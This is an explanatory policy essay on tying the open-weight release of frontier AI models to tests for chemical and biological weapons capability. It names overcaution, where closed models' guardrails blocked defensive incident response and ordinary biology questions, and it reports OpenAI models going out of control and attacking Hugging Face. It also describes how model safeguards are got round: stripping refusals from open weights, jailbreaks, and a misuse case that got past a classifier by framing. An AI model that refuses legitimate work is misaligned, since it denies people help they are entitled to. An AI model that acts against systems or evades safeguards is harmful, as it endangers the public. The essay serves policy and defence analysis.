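# Should open-weight release of frontier AI models depend on tests for chemical and biological weapons capability?

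## What open weights and tripwires are, and what has been proposed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can download, modify and run it. The Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind offer some open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Under one proposal, a developer would test its model before publishing it and keep the weights private if it found that the model could guide a novice to a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction.

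### Weights, and what publishing them does

A language model's weights are billions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model produces useful text. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying the file of trained weights costs little, and anyone with the file and powerful enough hardware can run the model.

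With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers or a licensed host's. Users' requests pass through machines that the company controls, so it can filter them, watch for patterns of misuse and ban accounts. In 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News reports that the company banned and reported accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do so only because the traffic ran through its own systems, whereas someone who runs an open-weight model at home sends no traffic to the developer.

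"Open source" differs from "open weights," though people often use the terms interchangeably. It refers to public source code and, in stricter usage, also to public training data or a full account of it, which would let others rebuild the model and not just run it. An open-weight release can keep all of that private. The distinction hardly matters for weapons risk, because the weights are what an attacker would need.

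Nobody can reverse an open-weight release. The developer can take the file off its own site but can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. Those copies don't include the filters and account bans of a hosted service, and users can remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says that her team evaluated several open-weight models and found removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". The model-sharing platform Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search word "abliterated", the usual label for a model altered so that it no longer refuses requests. A developer can fix a flaw in a closed model for every user at once, but with an open-weight model it can only publish a repaired version, and users can keep the flawed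 one.

### If-then commitments

The idea of tying release to a test result comes from a broader scheme called the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with the evaluation nonprofit METR, explained it for a general audience in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A company promises, or a regulator demands, that if a model has capability X, the company will delay deployment or development until protections Y are in place. Karnofsky sees this as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them late or never, because it requires protections once the capabilities appear but little more than some testing unless they do.

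Karnofsky's worked example is about chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make one that could kill on a large scale, and fewer still would want to. He cites congressional testimony that estimated that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public, and he notes that others might think the number is lower. He hypothesizes that a future model could advise any determined user as such an expert would, answering questions and diagnosing mistakes over months.

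The tripwire, Karnofsky's word for the capability that triggers the commitment, is the ability to "interactively advise a malicious actor" to the point where that person has "a substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. According to the footnotes, the person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. Karnofsky sets no threshold for "catastrophically damaging" but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a point of reference. His *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024) restates the tripwire for chemical and biological weapons only, with a human expert as the standard for the model's advice. It adds a separate tripwire for models that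 could strengthen the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and pairs each tripwire with a "limit evaluation", the hardest practicable test for it.

Crossing the tripwire triggers two protections:

- The developer may deploy the model only in ways that would make a determined person reliably fail to get such advice from it.
- The developer may store the model only where a terrorist or terrorist organisation would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

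Karnofsky writes that a developer unable to manage both should not deploy the model or even keep it, and this probably means pausing development once a model shows signs of approaching the threshold.

Publishing the weights of a model past the tripwire defeats both protections, because a terrorist can download the file and strip out the refusals. Karnofsky is guarded about whether such a model must stay closed. He writes that "there is a case" for a commitment under which a model with the tripwire capability "cannot be released as an open model", at least with current technology, but he then describes the benefits that would be lost. Open models let many people experiment, and they let researchers study AI risks without depending on a company for access, which could make it risky to criticise that company. He says some catastrophic risks might justify tighter restrictions on closed models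 without justifying the loss of public weights.

That last point depends on how much is lost with each protection. The developer of a closed model can add filters and better security and still have a product that gives customers most of its value. For an open model, the protection is to withhold the weights, and the public then loses everything that open weights would have given it. The risk therefore has to be larger to justify withholding them. Karnofsky calls it "an open question" whether any given if-then commitment makes sense for open models. He also reports that representatives of Meta, then the best-known developer of open models, had spoken of working on "no-go lines" of their own, so the idea of some limit was already familiar on that side of the debate.

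Karnofsky's other reservations apply to both closed and open models, though several matter more for open ones. He assumes only provisionally that some version of the chemical and biological commitment would do more good than harm. Controls on materials, such as those on DNA synthesis, might make the weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. Testers can probably never entirely rule out that a model has the capability, and new techniques may make a model more capable after it has been tested. If the capability is discovered later, the owner of a closed model can restrict access, which is impossible once the weights are public. Karnofsky also concedes that careful developers may limit themselves while careless ones continue, and he suggests that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause for that case.

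Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure, through his spouse, to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies sell access to closed models and could profit from a rule that stopped rivals from releasing their best weights. Readers therefore have reason to check his premises against other people's evidence, though he stops well short of the conclusion about open models that would serve his financial interest.

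### The thresholds developers have adopted

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had similar frameworks when Karnofsky wrote, and other companies have followed. By May 2025 the wording was similar enough that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, described an emerging consensus. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* describes the shared threshold as a model's ability to significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The table compares the companies' versions as of May 2025 with Karnofsky's.

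| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tripwire | College-educated person, no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months | A "substantial chance" of success, for instance above 10 percent | No baseline in the wording |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, funding and up to a year | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
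| OpenAI, High | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Low-resourced actor | "Substantial increase" in ability to cause a mass casualty event | Not stated |
| Amazon | Non-specialist | "Material uplift" that allows reliable production and deployment | Other public research and tools |

Karnofsky ties his tripwire to an outcome, the attacker's chance of success. Most of the companies measure uplift, the difference that the model makes over what a person could do without it. Karnofsky includes a control group without the model in his ideal experiment, but not in the tripwire itself. The baseline matters a good deal for open models. If testers compare a new model with whatever is public on the day, each open release raises the baseline for the next one, and a series of small increases could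 add up to a large one without any single increase counting as significant. Comparing every model with what was available in a fixed year prevents this. However, the Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed year may become too rigid as the surrounding risks change, and it treats the right baseline as unsettled.

The companies also give no numerical threshold. They use words like "significant", "meaningful" and "material", which have no agreed size, so each developer judges for itself. A critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI's definition could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Karnofsky's 10 percent is only an illustration, but a tester's claim about whether a model reaches it could be proved wrong.

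Company thresholds can also differ from Karnofsky's tripwire in the scale of harm they cover. OpenAI's High threshold covers "known biological or chemical threats", with no stated minimum of damage. The sarin that the cult Aum Shinrikyo released on Tokyo trains in 1995 killed 13 people, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Sarin is a known chemical threat, but an attack of that size is far smaller than the pandemic Karnofsky uses as his reference point. A model could therefore reach a company's threshold without reaching his tripwire.

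### Closed models at the threshold

Anthropic was the first of these companies to act as though a model might have reached the threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the protections of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which none of its earlier models had needed (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It had not found that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. But its policy also requires the higher standard when it has not yet determined that a model is far enough below the threshold, and Anthropic wanted to refine the protections before it needed them.

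Those protections show what Karnofsky's two conditions look like in practice. Automated classifiers check what users send and what the model returns, and they block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and trains new ones on what they find. It also uses more than 100 security controls to guard the weights. One requires two people to authorise access, and another limits how fast data can leave the servers, which would slow the theft of a file as large as the weights. None of these protections would work once the weights were published. The classifiers are separate programs on Anthropic's machines, and a person running the model elsewhere could leave them out.

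OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for users. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the company's first product classified as High for biological risk. This classification was also a precaution. OpenAI says in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it lacks "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It used nearly the same words soon afterwards for GPT-5's reasoning model.

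Anthropic has since renamed its thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if a person with basic technical training could get substantial help from it in producing a chemical or biological weapon of a known kind. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and concluded that it did not cross CB-2. Expert testers found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise did not notice. The company puts even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work, at CB-1, but acknowledges that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes that threshold.

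The upper threshold, CB-2, has become harder to apply. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company had recently reworded CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, describes a change from assisting moderately resourced expert teams to functionally substituting for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Under the older wording, significant uplift to well-resourced actors might well have counted as crossing the threshold.

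So closed models have "reached" the novice threshold only in the sense that their developers could not rule it out and chose to act as if the models had reached it. The developer of a closed model gives up fairly little by making that choice and can revise it later. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might loosen the Opus 4 protections if further tests came out well. The same caution applied to open weights would keep a model from the public on evidence that its own developer considers inconclusive. A rule for open models would have to specify whether it requires a demonstrated capability or only a failure to rule one out, and Karnofsky's short passage does not settle this.

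The question seemed less urgent in 2024, when Karnofsky thought that even the best models probably lacked the capability. OpenAI says that it first published its framework in 2023, well before models approached their present level. RAND's team now finds the capabilities of the open-weight models it tested "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, although Guerra stresses that getting information from a model is one small step in the long process of carrying out an attack. Governments have also begun to spend money on the problem. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

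### The main positions

Opponents of release argue that a developer should not publish the weights of a model that crosses the tripwire, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the file. Supporters of release, including many of the more than 70 companies that signed a public letter in July 2026, accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibition because defenders and researchers also need capable models. Advocates of staged release would give access first to vetted testers, then through a hosted service, and would publish the weights only after further checks. Guerra and her colleagues at RAND treat model safeguards as one layer of defence, alongside screening DNA orders, detecting misuse early and responding rapidly to any attack.

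## The case for withholding weights above the tripwire

The argument for keeping such a model's weights private has four steps:

1. A model past the tripwire increases the number of people who are able to cause mass death.
2. Its deployment safeguards do not bind anyone who holds the weights.
3. Nobody can monitor what people do with a downloaded model, and nobody can recall it.
4. The decision to release is therefore the only dependable point of control.

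### Who would use the help

The claim about numbers is partly true by definition. Karnofsky's tripwire is a model that gives a determined person without deep expertise a substantial chance of success, so any model that reaches it increases the number of people able to attack. The definition doesn't establish whether any of them would try.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that one person rarely has both. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. The people who most want to kill strangers usually lack the skill and patience. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and motive when it tried to weaponise anthrax in 1993, but it lacked expertise and used the wrong bacterial strain, according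 to *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a policy paper on open-weight models. Amodei fears that a model could supply the missing skill by coaching an ordinary person for weeks or months, much as a support line talks someone through a computer fault.

Amodei disputes sceptics' early claim that everything a model could offer was already on Google, and their later claim that models couldn't help with a whole weapons project. He writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Experiments would be needed to show how far such figures apply in a real laboratory.

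Amodei thinks the strongest objection is that biological weapons may not appeal to violent people, because the weapons can infect the attacker, are hard to aim and take months of patient work. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, makes a similar point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, where he says people should first ask about terrorism "why there is so little of it". Amodei answers that motives change, that the 9/11 hijackers were both patient and ideological, and that a rare motive has to arise only once. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as the means become widely available, but he sees a serious risk of a major one across millions of people over a few years.

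Past attacks can't settle this dispute, because almost everyone who has wanted to cause mass death has lacked the means, and nobody knows how many would have tried with a capable adviser. The first step of the argument is therefore an informed guess about intent, though it is well supported on ability.

### Safeguards, monitoring and recall

The second step of the argument is about who can remove a model's refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several ways to do it, including further training on harmful material and deleting the code that blocks harmful uses. It also notes that many users won't have the skill or the incentive. The novices the tripwire is about don't have to do it themselves, however. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the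 result for anyone to download. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such editing. If they succeed, this step will fail, but Guerra, of RAND, says it is unclear whether they ever will.

Release may also weaken the protections of other companies' models. Attackers can study an open model to find flaws that similar closed models share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these flaws are harder to find using only closed models.

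Some use of open-weight models can still be monitored. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so many people will rent access from a hosting company, which can check its customers and watch for misuse. Websites that distribute models can inspect modified versions. Developers can also embed a fingerprint in the weights that helps trace copies, although determined users can defeat it. Tse and colleagues consider these measures useful but incomplete. They also expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining such models takes money and expertise. Those requirements are an obstacle for a lone novice, but the obstacle will shrink as hardware gets cheaper.

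Recall is a simpler matter, because nobody has a way to do it, and an attacker has no reason to adopt a corrected version.

### Jailbreaks and theft of closed models

Closed models are not secure either. Users jailbreak them with prompts that get round their refusals, and a thief could steal the weights. Amodei concedes that "all models can be jailbroken", and Guerra says that closed models are not tamper-free. Supporters of withholding weights reply that the developer of a closed model can still detect misuse, ban the user and patch the weakness.

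The best public evidence for this reply is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them involved biology, and Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, sets out the details:

- In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay network behind them. The operator later came back under new identities. Its platform also passed prompts that Claude refused to other companies' models with looser safeguards.
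- Classifiers kept a researcher who was studying bird flu away from Anthropic's stronger models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with weaker ones over several weeks, and Anthropic judged that they gave only limited help.
- A grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, got past the classifier because it described the aim as weakening the virus. Claude Opus 5 helped to prepare the whole application in about an hour.

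The two remaining cases involved toxins, and Anthropic banned those accounts too. So the company did detect, ban and learn, but imperfectly and sometimes late. The users were working scientists, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company can't "assert that they intended harm". The cases are good evidence that a developer can see suspicious work on its own servers, but weaker evidence that it would stop a novice building a weapon.

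Even so, the visibility is useful. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 research efforts of possible concern, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Anthropic argues that companies like it now see threats that governments can't.

Patching is harder to assess. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a successful fix. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received early access to the OpenAI model in October 2026 and found that one early variant, which ran without the separate classifiers, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, and released the model in November. But OpenAI made this fix before release, when the developer of an open model could have done the same. A closed model's advantage begins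 after release, when someone discovers a weakness that the testers missed.

Patches and bans do not help once the weights are stolen, because the thief is in the same position as someone who downloaded them. Theft still spreads the model less than publication does, because it gives the weights to one capable group, which may keep them secret, rather than to everyone at once.

### The decision to release

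The fourth step concludes that release is the only dependable point of control. That is close to correct for the developer but less convincing for society as a whole, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and a way to spread the agent. Soon after Claude Opus 4 came out in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that he thought much better screening of DNA orders could eliminate most of the risk from a model that helps amateurs.

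Suppliers' screening of orders for genetic sequences is not yet dependable. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and he notes that no US federal rule requires suppliers to check. He supports requiring screening in addition to safeguards on models. Restricting release is therefore the only dependable control at present, though governments could make this less true by requiring suppliers to screen orders.

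Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding weights delays only people who have no other route to a similar capability. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal weights, buy access through intermediaries, train a copy on a closed model's answers or use a comparable foreign release. Small hospitals and volunteer software maintainers mostly can't do these things. Withholding could therefore hold back defenders for longer than the sophisticated attackers it is meant to stop.

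Commey puts this into a formula. If a group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the fraction of the model's usefulness that an immediate release adds for that group at that date. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so after one year release adds about 39 percent of the model's usefulness for the attackers and 50 percent for the defenders. These rates are assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that release is better. Each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, is best under some settings.

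The third group, opportunistic attackers, is the most relevant to this debate. They have almost no substitutes for the model, so its release gives them nearly its full benefit. They are also the people the tripwire describes. Withholding weights is therefore a poor tool against a state weapons programme but a much better one against a determined amateur, as long as no other developer publishes an equally capable model.

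### Attack and defence in biology

The July 2026 industry letter argues that defenders need broad access to capable models. In a reply that Anthropic published that month, Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone "quickly weaponize pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials", while defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

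Defending against a biological attack is harder than defending against a cyberattack because more work remains after a model has given its answer. Once released, a virus can spread without further effort by the attacker, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine or treatment, manufacture it and deliver it to millions of people. A better model may speed up vaccine design, but it does much less for trials, manufacturing and distribution. In computer security, a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it with software, and Amodei thinks defence has a better chance of keeping up with attack there.

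Amodei presents the asymmetry as a worry and wants testing to settle the matter. He also accepts that early detection, air disinfection and faster vaccines could eventually shift the balance. The argument applies mainly to contagious agents. Nerve gas does not spread from victim to victim, so the argument offers little support for including chemical weapons in the tripwire. It also justifies withholding weights only if defenders can get most of what they need without public weights, for example through a closed model that gives verified researchers wider access.

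Amodei's policy is milder than his critics have suggested. He writes that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would be useless against terrorists, in his view, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asks for three things:

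- Governments should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.
- They should deter the large-scale copying of closed models through their answers.
- They should require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

He adds that the tests would work only if they were global, so China would need to take part. In June, Anthropic (2026) had already asked governments to require tests of the most capable models for catastrophic risks, with outside evaluators, and to invest in making biological attacks harder to carry out.

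Mandatory testing can prevent a release only if somebody has the power to stop a model that fails. In summarizing his position, Amodei mentions the test but not what should happen when a model fails it. His reasons nevertheless support a condition on release, since he stresses that nobody can withdraw published weights.

Anthropic sells closed models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American companies from competition but says this was never his goal. This conflict of interest is a reason to look for the same argument from people whose own interests it would hurt.

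### A lower threshold for open models

One such source is Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. In November 2026, it and Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, issued the framework by Tse and colleagues. They recommend that a developer suspend or postpone release when a model crosses a "red line", a boundary for unacceptable risk in areas including biology. They also argue that an open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one.

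One argument for withholding weights starts from a fixed level of acceptable harm and compares how capable open and closed models can be before they exceed it. A closed model's developer can reduce the danger with filters, account checks and bans, so the model can be more capable before the harm becomes unacceptable. An open model has none of these protections, and it reaches every kind of user, from people who never alter a model to teams with resources comparable to the developer's. As an invented illustration, suppose that a hosted service stops nine out of ten dangerous attempts. If the same people made the same attempts with an unfiltered model, it would cause as much harm even if each attempt were only a tenth as likely to succeed as one that the hosted service fails to stop.

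Tse and colleagues also want developers to test a closed model as a finished service, with its protections switched on. For an open model, they want developers to measure the most that a well-resourced team could get out of the weights by training them further. A developer that tests open models this way and also sets a lower threshold for them has to avoid correcting twice for the same danger. Testing the model with its refusals stripped out already accounts for the missing refusals, so only the lack of monitoring and the wider range of users still justify a lower threshold.

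The framework gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be, and it allows the threshold to move. A society that screens DNA orders and responds quickly to outbreaks can tolerate a more capable open model, and open weights may help build those defences. A release also adds little risk if it only provides what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives extra weight to how far a model goes beyond existing technology, because so little can be done after an open release. If similar open models are already available, this comparison makes release easier to justify, while a lower fixed threshold makes it harder.

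### A break-even calculation

The argument so far is about danger, and a decision also has to count what the public loses. Withholding does more good than release when

**n × Δp × D > B − B′**

Here n is the number of would-be attackers a year, Δp is how much public weights raise each one's chance of success, and D is the number of deaths per success. B is the yearly benefit of public weights, and B′ is the part of B that other forms of access, such as a hosted service, would preserve. Both are measured in lives-equivalent, the number of lives saved that would be worth as much.

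All the numbers in the table are invented. They show how the formula behaves and are not estimates of the real risk.

| Case | n | Δp | D | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic-scale weapon | 100 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Smaller weapon | 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Pandemic-scale weapon, few attackers | 5 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Pandemic-scale weapon, slight help | 100 | 0.001% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

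Suppose, again with invented numbers, that public weights are worth 50,000 lives-equivalent a year and that other access preserves 40,000 of them. Withholding the weights would then lose 10,000 a year, and it is clearly justified only in the first case. With 100 attackers and an added chance of 0.1 percent, the break-even point is 100,000 deaths per successful attack. If other access preserved nothing, withholding would lose all 50,000 and the break-even point would rise to 500,000 deaths.

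Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a tenfold change in any of them changes the toll tenfold. The result therefore depends most on the least certain inputs. A successful attack can kill anywhere from a dozen or so people with nerve gas to millions with a pandemic, so the type of weapon matters more than almost anything else. This is a reason to tie the tripwire to mass death rather than to any known chemical or biological threat. The number of attackers and the help each one gets are also uncertain by large factors. With good alternative access, though, withholding the weights can forfeit only a fraction of the total benefit.

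The harm would also be uneven over time. In the pandemic case, 100 attackers with an added chance of 0.1 percent each produce, on average, one extra success every ten years. About nine years in ten would pass with no extra success, and the chance of a whole decade without one would be better than one in three. A few quiet years after a release would therefore be weak evidence that it had been safe.

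The inequality leaves out time. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but a developer that withholds them can publish later, when it knows more or DNA screening has improved, and lose only the benefits of release in the meantime. This favours waiting when the two sides of the inequality are close, provided somebody uses the delay to learn something.

Greenblatt estimates that open models able to help amateurs significantly would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-protected closed models had that ability. He assumes that they would add a "somewhat more than 0.1%" chance each year of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he puts at 30 million deaths. Exactly 0.1 percent would give 30,000 deaths a year, so his total implies a chance nearer 0.3 percent or deaths from other attacks as well. He calls the estimate quite uncertain. At $1 million to $10 million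 per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To match that, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1 to 1 percent more than the same models would if they stayed closed, and he doubts that they would.

Yet Greenblatt concludes that the benefits of release probably outweigh this toll. He puts the chance that AI systems take over from humans at roughly 30 percent, and thinks open weights reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Without that reduction, he would conclude that the harms outweigh the benefits. He would not campaign for such releases, which he describes as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain.

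A commenter on the essay replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, so keeping only the largest closed would preserve most of the research benefit. Greenblatt agreed that the size of the benefit was very uncertain. He also writes that the benefit would be substantially smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models. He thinks open weights will probably do more harm than good once models can significantly speed up AI research, and he leans the same way, with less confidence, for models that can speed up biological weapons development.

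## The case for releasing them anyway

The American technology industry and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt have both defended releasing very capable open-weight models, but they disagree about the effects. The industry says open weights make people safer because defenders can use them as well as attackers. Greenblatt expects them to cause a great many deaths once they can help amateurs make biological weapons. He still leans towards release because he thinks open weights reduce a larger danger by enough to outweigh those deaths.

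### The industry letter

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration could ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had been weighing options since 2025. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* listed among them a sanctions list, security warnings, and an executive order that would make American companies liable for the Chinese models they host. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, or training one model on another's answers.

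The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's copy from that day lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Later that day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32, including OpenAI. The total passed 70 by the end of July. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 235 for 2 August, and Microsoft gives more than 270 for 3 August. Google, Amazon and SpaceX are on the August list, but Anthropic is not.

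Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that open weights could spread the use of AI and so increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Cloud companies rent out the machines that run open models, and start-ups use these models to avoid the prices of the leading closed ones. Palantir is working with Nvidia on custom open-weight models for American government agencies, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*.

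The companies that sell closed models have the opposite financial interest, so motives are a poor guide to which side is right. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all missing from the letter when it appeared, would gain most from a crackdown. The New York Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. It quoted a former Commerce Department official who called the dispute a "cage fight" mostly about money and market power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had taken no part in any talks with the administration about a ban.

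### Defenders, examiners and single points of failure

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they give three reasons why governments should not respond with a prohibition:

- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.
- When anyone can examine a model, more people find its flaws and develop safeguards for it, as happened with open-source software.
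- Closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders can't see. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure.

A cyberattack that month supports the point about defenders. OpenAI models that had gone out of control attacked Hugging Face, whose staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but its guardrails could not distinguish this defensive work from an attack. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and contained the attack "very quickly", the company's head of machine learning told CNBC, whose report Formosa Deportiva reproduces in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Hugging Face has a stake in the story because it distributes open models, but a closed model's filter did hinder its defence during a real attack, and it succeeded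 with a model it could run itself.

### From computer security to biology

The signatories mention cyberattackers but never biology, so their argument about defenders needs some work before it applies to the tripwire.

In computer security, attackers and defenders both search programs for flaws, so a model that is good at this helps both. The tripwire concerns a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon, whereas a team designing a vaccine or planning its manufacture needs help with mostly different problems. But vaccine laboratories also grow viruses, and a filter may block their questions along with an attacker's. The writer Scott Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* about how quickly Claude Fable "seizes up" at a biology question, though he adds that it has since improved slightly. Biologists can therefore run into the same obstacle as Hugging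 Face did.

A developer could more easily make an exception for organisations that develop vaccines, track outbreaks or screen DNA orders than for Hugging Face. Every business with a computer network has to defend itself, and no AI company could vet them all. Far fewer organisations do this biological work, so a developer could plausibly check who they are and give them a less restricted model. That weakens the case for giving the weights to everyone, provided the developer actually grants such access and small or foreign laboratories can get it too.

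The comparison with open-source software also works less well here. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maintainers publish a fix and most users install it, because the flaw endangers them. If someone finds that a public model gives good advice on making a weapon, the flaw endangers other people, and anyone who wants that advice will keep the old copy. Outside examiners can still check a developer's claims about its model and learn which steps of a weapons project it makes easier. Governments could use those findings to tighten controls on materials. But the findings would be more useful before release, when the developer could still act on them.

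Of the arguments for open release, the one about concentration of power holds up best when applied to biology. A rule that covers only models able to help make weapons of mass destruction could still keep nearly every leading model closed. This would happen if skill in biology comes with general ability and regulators are as cautious as Anthropic, which already treats even its small Haiku 5.5 as having reached the novice threshold, as a precaution. The public would then depend on a few companies for all the uses of AI that have nothing to do with weapons. This is a serious objection to a rule that restricts a model whenever its developer can't rule the capability out.

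The letter is less of an objection to a rule that requires a demonstrated capability. The signatories oppose a prohibition and "premature restrictions", but they favour rigorous evaluation and protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". A company could sign all of that and still agree to withhold a model that had failed a good test. But the word "harms" is ambiguous. The letter leaves room for such a rule if the word includes harm that a controlled experiment shows to be likely, but not if somebody has to be hurt first. In a pandemic, evidence of actual harm would come too late to be of much use.

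Some other defenders of open models accept that a limit might exist. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* stresses that the largest models are too expensive for most people to run, but concedes that cybersecurity abuse might make release above some capability threshold "morally grey". The programmer who blogs as antirez doesn't think open models are the danger, but one of his two greatest worries is "the virus case", in which a few individuals bring about an apocalypse.

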